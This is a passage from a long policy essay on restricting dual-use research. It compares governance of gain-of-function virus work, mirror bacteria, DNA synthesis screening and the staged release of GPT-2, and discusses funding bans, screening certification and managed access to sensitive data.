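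Fouchier has a point about the records, since extra precautions should reduce the risk. But extremely low estimates come from multiplying several small probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take the drugs nor isolate, so one mistake defeats two safeguards. A national funding rule also has to cover laboratories less careful than the one in Rotterdam. The risk per laboratory is probably low, but nobody can say with much confidence how low, and the potential harm is so large that even a yearly chance of one in 100,000 would be worth worrying about.

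The benefits are also hard to measure. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports that some experts still doubt that the riskiest work is useful for surveillance, as critics of the bird flu papers did, though routine gain-of-function methods help scientists develop vaccines and treatments. Racaniello answers that nobody can predict where the next valuable result will come from. This is true of basic research in general, but it would justify almost any experiment. Lipsitch and Galvani proposed safer ways to get much of the same information, though Kawaoka disputes that these would be enough.

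### The argument over vague wording

The argument for a ban is that review has failed to stop research that should never take place. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". The United States Government also presents the policy as a single clear standard to replace several "complex and subjective" ones, and expects the independent body to restore public trust.

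The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) disputes the claim that the policy is clear. It calls the distinction between banned and potential cases ambiguous and warns that broad definitions combined with high penalties will hold back infectious disease research. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on" all such research.

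The microbiologists' society represents people who want the grants, so its opposition is unsurprising. Lipsitch's criticism is more informative because he has campaigned for stricter controls for over a decade and cautiously supported the 2025 order. He told Reardon that the ways officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A Chinese translation of the *Science* article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), also reports that he and Gronvall expect the uncertainty to discourage studies with almost no risk of causing disease.

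Gronvall also objects that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The policy partly accounts for this, because it relies on what experts would expect beforehand and requires a prompt report of any surprising result. But it also permits penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected danger, so scientists could be punished for an honest mistake.

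Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training than prohibit research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This approach would suit the tuberculosis projects, since ordinary containment can handle the modest risk they pose. It is less convincing for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because a single containment failure might start one. Agencies could answer many of the objections by publishing worked examples of experiments that are banned, subject to review, and exempt.

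### Private money and the Risky Research Review Act

The ban applies only to federal funding. A university that receives federal life-science money must also check its privately funded projects and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones each year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. The policy also encourages companies and institutes without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that refusing may affect their chances of federal funding later. NIH's draft biosafety policy would bind universities' privately funded projects too.

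A scientist with a private donor could continue an experiment that NIH had refused to fund, subject to other laws, mainly the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. The government concedes in a footnote that it needs new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. The research could also move abroad. An anonymous covid-19 researcher pointed out that other countries have different rules, and asked who would do the work if American-funded teams did not.

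The Risky Research Review Act addresses a different weakness, the funder's control over the final decision. Under the July policy, the independent body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides. The bill would create a board within the executive branch to decide on federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A Senate committee approved a version with bipartisan support in September 2024, and the bill returned in the next Congress as S. 854.

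A binding board would reduce the conflict of interest that critics have seen in NIH since the 1970s. It would also be harder for a new president to abolish, whereas the executive branch has rewritten its policies repeatedly since 2014. But the president would appoint the members, and an agency that understood the science better could not overrule the board if it wrongly rejected a project.

Suitable members might also be hard to find. Pandora Report's *A Risky Review of Research* (2024) welcomed a revision that broadened the board's range of expertise, but warned that loosely drafted conflict-of-interest rules could disqualify many well-qualified people. The field is small, and many of the virologists who best understand these experiments have received federal grants. The board would review only proposals for federal funding, so it would have no control over private research.

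## Mirror bacteria: refusing funds before the technology exists

Scientists asked funders to refuse work on mirror bacteria when creating them was probably at least a decade away. By contrast, the gain-of-function experiments that American officials restricted had been going on in laboratories for years.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed units in DNA and RNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because it works in small steps, and every molecule would have to be reversed at once. But scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

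A mirror bacterium on its own would behave like its ordinary counterpart, but its contact with other life could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may fit an immune receptor as badly as a left hand fits a right glove. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production in animals. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. One strain might infect people, animals and plants, because it would not need special adaptations to each host.

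Mirror bacteria would also have fewer enemies in soil and water. Viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria, but in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak calls it "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist natural phages. But much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Scientists who share Szostak's concern predicted in a National Academies presentation, *Mirror life* (2025), that mirror bacteria would reproduce at a somewhat lower rate and die at a much lower rate.

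A population of mirror bacteria would grow only if its cells divided faster than they died. To take invented numbers, suppose 10% of the cells in a stable natural population divide each day and 10% die. If 6% of the cells in a mirror population divided each day and 2% died, it would grow by 4% a day and double about every 18 days. If food were so scarce that only 1% divided, and 2% still died, the population would die out. Experts disagree about which outcome is more likely. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

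### The warning of December 2024

A letter in *Science* raised the danger in 1992, but funders kept treating mirror cells as an interesting challenge. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to "design, construct and safely deploy" them, and that public funders in China and Europe supported related work. Some enthusiasts thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined a separate biology that would not interact with the rest of life. The later warning was that this same isolation would leave other life unable to stop mirror organisms.

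The biologist Kevin Esvelt began looking into the risk after the foundation Open Philanthropy started funding his biosecurity research in 2019. In February 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Relman was troubled instead, and later said that the scientists working on the question had hoped for a fatal flaw in their logic and "could not find one" (Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*).

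On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists from several continents. Church signed, as did others whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria. Most of the group had initially doubted that the risk was serious. They concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not claim that catastrophe was likely.

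According to a summary of the report by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the group asked scientists to pause research towards mirror life and funders to commit to not supporting it. Adamala and colleagues also wanted governments to consider new laws and to monitor purchases of some mirror-image materials. They would lift the restriction only if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

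Publishing all this created an attention hazard by alerting the world to a potential weapon that almost nobody was pursuing. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report concluded that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody objected. Funders also had little reason to refuse such work until somebody explained the danger. A private warning might have reached the largest funders, but it could hardly have created a norm across the field.

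### The case against relying on containment

The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 relied partly on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could similarly make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues argue that this safeguard would be insufficient because the bacteria might evolve a way around it and staff make mistakes even in high-containment laboratories. Someone could also remove the safeguard deliberately, or use the published method to build a strain without one.

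The argument about accidents is the weaker part of the case for refusing funds. A mirror strain that only just met NIH's 1976 standard for weakened hosts, one survivor in 100 million cells, could leave 10,000 survivors after a one-litre spill. A second, independent safeguard that failed just as rarely would cut the chance of even one survivor to about 1 in 10,000. Real safeguards may fail together, for instance if a technician grows the wrong strain, and a single mirror survivor would matter far more than the ordinary bacteria considered in 1976, which natural enemies could control. Still, careful engineering could probably make accidental escape rare.

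A safeguard in one laboratory would not prevent misuse by another laboratory that has read the paper, and Adamala and colleagues think removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy. Governments face a similar problem with natural pathogens, which already exist. The option of never creating mirror bacteria seems a good reason to treat them differently.

Treatments would not solve the problem either. According to the National Academies presentation, some antibiotics may work on mirror bacteria, and scientists could develop more. Doctors could give these to patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Releasing mirror-image phages might limit the bacteria's numbers, but according to the technical report, quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks, there is "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage this way. People might also not notice an escape in time. Attendees at a 2025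 US National Academies workshop listed how to detect mirror cells among the open technical questions (National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026)).

The case against relying on containment assumes that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the group fears. If immune systems handled them well, ordinary laboratory precautions might be enough. But making the bacteria seems to offer little benefit, because chemists can already produce useful mirror molecules more safely, without a living cell.

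### From warnings to a funding rule

Support for the warning spread quickly, but most of it took the form of advice.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Signatories at the Asilomar anniversary meeting | Declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Declaration |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Advice |
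| 2025 | Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | Examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings | Advice |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse | Guidance |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit | Announced that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms | Covers its own grants |
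| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Warned of a possible catastrophic threat to humanity | Advice |
| July 2026 | US government | Banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms | Binding on federal funding |

Scientists also discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025 and in Manchester that September. Organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026. The 2025 meetings helped build agreement but produced no rules.

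Somewhat fewer people reached this view independently than the number of events suggests. People who wrote the warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund also requested the US workshop, according to the National Academies. It provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations, and two of the group's four co-chairs signed the 2024 warning (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). The German review is better evidence because a standing national committee checked the analysis.

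The *Bio Funders Compact*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is a more general pledge. Funders who sign it promise to review the safety and security of proposals before funding them, and to check on researchers afterwards. The text does not mention mirror life. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* suggests using the compact to restrict money for high-risk mirror research, but signatories have not promised this. The compact is voluntary, but it suggests that funders write security rules into grant agreements and suspend funding for serious violations. Those rules would bind the researchers who took the money.

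The US ban has more force, although it addresses mirror organisms only in two identical footnotes. The footnotes count creating a mirror organism as making a biological agent more harmful, which is the first of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. The ban covers research that "seeks" such an outcome, so an agency must refuse to fund a project to build a mirror bacterium even if success is decades away. The research must also be capable of serious harm to society, so an applicant might argue that a heavily weakened strain was safe. The policy does not define "mirror organism" or cover the steps towards one. The ban also does not apply to companies using only their own money.

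Even so, refusing funds may work unusually well here. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that overcoming the technical hurdles may take more than ten years, and that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten this. Few sponsors could pay so much. They still worry that the research could move elsewhere, and want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to commit to refusing funds. The UN board expects progress in related fields to make the work cheaper, which would weaken the cost barrier.

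### How strong is the evidence of danger?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system is weak. In Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, he points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Other researchers note that immune systems also recognise sugar structures called glycans, whose handedness varies between species. Perrin adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant natural pathogens to be the greater danger.

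Perrin's evidence makes the outcome less certain, but it does not show that the body would defeat an infection. An immune system might detect a mirror fragment and still fail to kill a living mirror cell. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work, but this evidence is also weak because nobody has tested the drugs on a mirror bacterium. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

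Scientists can reduce this uncertainty without making the organism. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) suggests testing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, because they face much the same difficulty as mirror bacteria would in the wild. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Reassuring results would be the kind of evidence that the 2024 group said could change its mind.

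Ellington also questioned the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. Estimates of how long it might take for mirror life to become possible range from 10 to 30 years. But refusing funds disrupts little work while nobody is known to be pursuing the goal, and it would disrupt more once laboratories had staff and equipment devoted to it. The more serious worry, which Ireland reports from the biomedical and biotechnology sectors, is that restrictions will spread to useful chemistry.

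### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and they are less likely to provoke an unwanted immune response. They also help researchers work out the structures of proteins. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on this work, or on most attempts to build synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. But progress in either field could make a mirror bacterium easier to build.

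The simplest rule would stop only projects that aim to create mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that this was "a simple ask" and was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already imposed a moratorium. Such a rule would not restrict useful chemistry, but researchers with other aims could still complete most of the steps toward mirror life.

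Adamala and colleagues would therefore also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a full set of the proteins a mirror cell would need. A related proposal would legally limit what DNA manufacturers can sell. It would ban anything resembling a large part of a mirror genome but could still allow mirror DNA containing a few genes. Such a limit would be easier to check than a scientist's intentions, though officials would have to stop buyers from splitting a large order among several suppliers.

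The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in every cell, and a mirror version might make drug manufacturing much easier, but it would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it on the condition that nobody ever put it into an organism or synthetic cell. That condition has the same weakness as engineered containment, because the scientists who accept it cannot make others who learn the method follow it.

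Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. His company would benefit from a line that leaves mirror proteins unrestricted, but the argument is sound. The National Academies presentation in April 2025 similarly opposed funding research intended to establish "key enabling technologies". It did not settle which technologies those are, so a broad reading could stop work that the same scientists had promised to protect.

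### Why agreement came more easily than on gain-of-function research

A ban on mirror bacteria threatened nobody's current project, and several of the people who had wanted to make them had changed their minds. The bird flu researchers, by contrast, had finished experiments, papers in press and a plausible claim that their results would help health agencies. The benefits of mirror research were also easier to separate from the danger than those of the flu papers, where editors could not separate the two, because chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria.

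Governments also had less at stake. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when diplomats tried to control them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria are much less attractive as a weapon because they could destroy their maker's own crops. Still, analysts at the research organisation RAND have considered scenarios in which political tension leads a state to develop a new biological weapon anyway.

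The agreement covers mirror organisms, but mirror ribosomes remain in dispute. It might weaken if mirror cells became commercially valuable. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and another signatory, told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment.

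## DNA synthesis screening: grant conditions that require a technical safeguard

A legal limit on mirror genomes would depend on the companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies already check orders for sequences from ordinary pathogens, and since 2024 the US government has tried to get the rest to do so by attaching a condition to research grants. Grant recipients can continue their research, but they must buy their DNA from a company that screens orders.

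### How companies check an order

Biologists often order genes online from companies that build the DNA from chemical units called nucleotides and ship it to the laboratory. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser.

Two events alerted people to the risk. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to pose as little hazard as possible, for delivery to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies responded.

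Software compares each order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a human expert reviews the order. The company also checks who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. It can't judge an order by the sequence alone, because a vaccine laboratory may well need part of a dangerous virus. Warning signs include a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job, or an odd payment method. The company can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

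A customer refused by one company can try another, though. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that this can work even when both companies screen, because each has kept its own list of dangerous sequences. Many companies may not screen at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

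The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of providers screened and those providers caught 90% of dangerous orders, a malicious buyer who picked one provider at random would succeed 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). With three independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. If the first refusal led to an arrest, that chance would stay at 28%, so reporting refused orders matters nearly as much as refusing them. A buyer who knew which providers didn't screen would succeed every time, which is why Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers are lax.

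### How a condition on buyers affects sellers

The idea of using grants to require screening is almost as old as screening itself. In December 2006 the NSABB, the board that later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended that the government tie federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and it needed no new regulator. The health department issued the guidance in 2010, a year after five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol.

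By 2015 most companies were following the guidance, according to a report that Epstein and colleagues cite. The report added that federally funded scientists made up so much of the US market that a rule about where they could buy synthetic DNA would give companies a strong incentive to comply.

The White House adopted this approach in April 2024, when its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework was meant to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Anyone with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. No law required a company to screen, but one that refused would lose these customers.

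Federally funded researchers are valuable customers for DNA synthesis companies. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, cite estimates that the government funds about 75% of US life-science research and that American buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. A foreign company that wants to sell to these researchers has to meet the same standard. NIH's 1976 rules created demand for weakened bacteria in much the same way, but they applied to laboratories that NIH funded, whereas the 2024 framework used grants to influence companies that might never have received one.

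Verification was the framework's weak point, because suppliers only had to declare that they complied. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither had produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The purchasing rule was due to take effect on 26 April, and nine days later Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

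### The policy of November 2026

The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy keeps the condition on buyers but replaces suppliers' own declarations with certification. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock attacks to see what they miss. The software providers will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities.

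Researchers and universities that break the rules face the same penalties as under the July policy on gain-of-function research. The government is phasing in the requirements and expects them to be fully in force in October 2027.

Other governments have relied on advice or are still writing laws.

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy on synthesis screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
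| US Congress | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | S. 3741 would extend screening to the private sector | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

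The EU proposal is the most forceful of these. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026 with support from both parties. NTI wants the two bills merged and passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

### A flaw patched before publication

Screening software also has to keep up with advances in biology. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) summarises a *Science* paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, who found that the software failed to detect some hazardous proteins redesigned with AI. Publishing the finding immediately would have told attackers about the gap while it was still open.

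Wittmann and Horvitz described the problem in an internal Microsoft report dated 27 October 2023. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that they and their colleagues then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop patches. The paper came out on 2 October 2025, 23 months after the internal report, when the patches were already in use. This resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, but the delay was much longer than the usual 90 days.

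After the patches, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, Donlon reported in the trade publication GlobalSpec. The 3% it missed are a good reason to keep checking customers as well as sequences. However, the sequences were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the actual proteins would behave, so the missed sequences may have posed less danger in practice than their number implies.

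This is close to the best case for delay, because the researchers could identify the defenders, warn them privately and give them patches to install. But the patches don't help with suppliers that don't install them or don't screen at all, and other design methods may reveal new gaps. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered it a bigger challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous, since existing software looks for known ones. Mehta and Hopkins hope that standards based on what a sequence does, rather than on a fixed list, will be harder to evade.

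### Who may see the data

Wittmann and colleagues still had to decide what to do with their data and code. Full publication would have let every screening company test its own product, but also helped anyone trying to evade screening. Redaction, which the NSABB proposed for the bird flu papers in 2011, would have kept the details from both groups.

The paper describes the problem and the remedy, but the sensitive material is available only through managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit launched in 2024, handles requests for it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so a scientist who needs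 only a summary doesn't have to receive everything.

Nobody had a system like this ready for the bird flu papers. Wittmann and colleagues designed theirs while preparing their own paper, and their problem was easier because the main users of their data are people who build or test screening software. That is probably a much smaller group than the laboratories and health agencies with some claim to see the flu details. Most companies can also protect themselves by installing a patch, without seeing the data.

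Letting a non-profit choose among applicants avoids some of the legal trouble of 2011. But the committee has to judge what counts as legitimate research, and an affiliation is easier to check than a person's intentions, so a capable scientist at a little-known institution may find it harder to get access than someone at a famous university. The committee also has an incentive to be too strict, because a leak would embarrass it, while few people would hear about a useful study it prevented. IBBIS develops its own free screening software, so it could have to judge a request from someone who works on a rival product. Publishing the number of requests and refusals, with reasons, would help outsiders judge whether the committee is fair.

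Approved scientists can check the results, which redaction would have made much harder. Everyone else has to trust those scientists and the journal's reviewers. This is a loss for science, though a smaller one than if only the original team had the data. Checking is also safer than it was for the bird flu experiments, because scientists can rerun the software without making any protein.

The arrangement probably can't keep the information secret forever. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source design software, so another team could rediscover the weakness, and each approved applicant is another person who might leak the files. IBBIS must also find the money and staff to review requests for as long as the data are dangerous. But the secrecy may not need to last long, because the files will become less useful to an attacker as more companies install the patches. The committee could then release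 some of the tiers.

### Small firms, benchtop machines and private buyers

Screening is expensive mainly because experts have to investigate the software's false alarms. DNA has become much cheaper, so their time takes up a growing share of the cost of an order. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check with no human review, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan within months, after critics said it was weaker than the screening many companies already did.

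Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Free software helps small companies comply. Besides the IBBIS tool, they can use SecureDNA, which compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so that customers can keep their designs confidential and nobody can mine the database for a list of dangerous sequences. Companies still have to pay an expert to investigate alarms, but NIST's list should at least spare them from deciding which sequences are dangerous.

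Another reply is that responsible companies lose out under patchy rules, because their competitors can skip the checks and charge less. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would give companies that meet the standard an advantage. This is convincing for the large companies that already screen, several of which have endorsed legislation, but less so for a small company that would have to start paying for screening.

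Benchtop synthesisers pose a different problem because their owners don't have to order DNA from anyone. The 2024 framework covered sales of the machines and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said manufacturers should build screening into them. The new policy requires a machine to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall is worried about the many machines already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to.

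James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, responds to general concerns about DNA synthesisers by pointing to several layers of control. Manufacturers can check who buys a synthesiser, just as DNA companies check their customers (AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025)). That would stop some dangerous buyers, but a machine can change hands after the first sale.

The gap for private buyers looks more serious. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy can stop that person only if it leads suppliers to screen every order. A company that has paid for a screening system may decide to use it on all its orders, as Kevin Esvelt told *Science* he hoped. According to NTI, though, the policy does not require this, and a company with only private customers has little reason to start screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight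 of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged officials to seek clearer authority from Congress to regulate sales of synthetic DNA. An open letter of 3 June 2026 from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). A law covering every sale in the United States would close the domestic gap and be harder for a new president to undo. Buyers could still order from abroad, where many suppliers have no obligation to screen.

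Esvelt also fears that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. In 2004, George Church suggested a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies. Sending flagged orders to federal authorities is a step in that direction. Gronvall adds that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Screening orders can't catch this, but that is a weak reason to leave the gaps in screening open, since screening and preparedness don't conflict.

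The new policy's certification and mock attacks address the old complaint about weak auditing, if NIST can carry them out. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time with no guarantee of funding. Esvelt expects a heavy workload for university biosafety officers too. If NIST falls behind, the government may have to postpone the October 2027 deadline or leave scientists with very few certified suppliers.

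## GPT-2 and open-weight AI models: staged release when copies cannot be recalled

The committee that controls access to Microsoft's screening data can still turn away the next applicant if something goes wrong. A company that publishes an AI model's weights loses that option, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The best-known early argument about this was in 2019 over GPT-2, which looks very weak by the standards of 2026.

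### OpenAI's decision in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, though a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model instead.

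OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 to cheaply produce misleading news articles, impersonations, spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would initially limit how many groups could publish something similar and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision".

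In May OpenAI turned this one-off decision into a staged release of four sizes.

| Released | Parameters | Share of the full model | Readers' credibility rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | about a quarter | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | about half | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI and its partners looked for

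*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the research done between stages of GPT-2's release. OpenAI made agreements with four institutions, which studied how readers respond to generated text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. The agreements took a lot of negotiation, so OpenAI published a template for others to use.

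Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University ran the reader studies. They first had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and selected the best few continuations. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions reached about 75%, statistically similar to the figure for the real articles. Kreps and McCain then automated the process to imitate someone producing propaganda in bulk. The table shows the ratings from that test.

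The last increase in model size raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason to release the full model. The small gain is not entirely reassuring, because it was partly due to readers already believing the smaller model's text, and many who noticed mistakes explained them away.

Text from the larger models was harder to detect. A simple classifier told human text from machine text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but the company didn't think this was good enough to use alone. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts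 would be false alarms.

OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical skill and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI found no working tools for misuse, but its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues concede that the monitoring could easily have missed a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

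### Two students reproduce it

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted code from Grover, the fake news generator, and rebuilt the training data from links posted on Reddit. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests they ran. They argued that withholding a model was pointless if so many people could copy it, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

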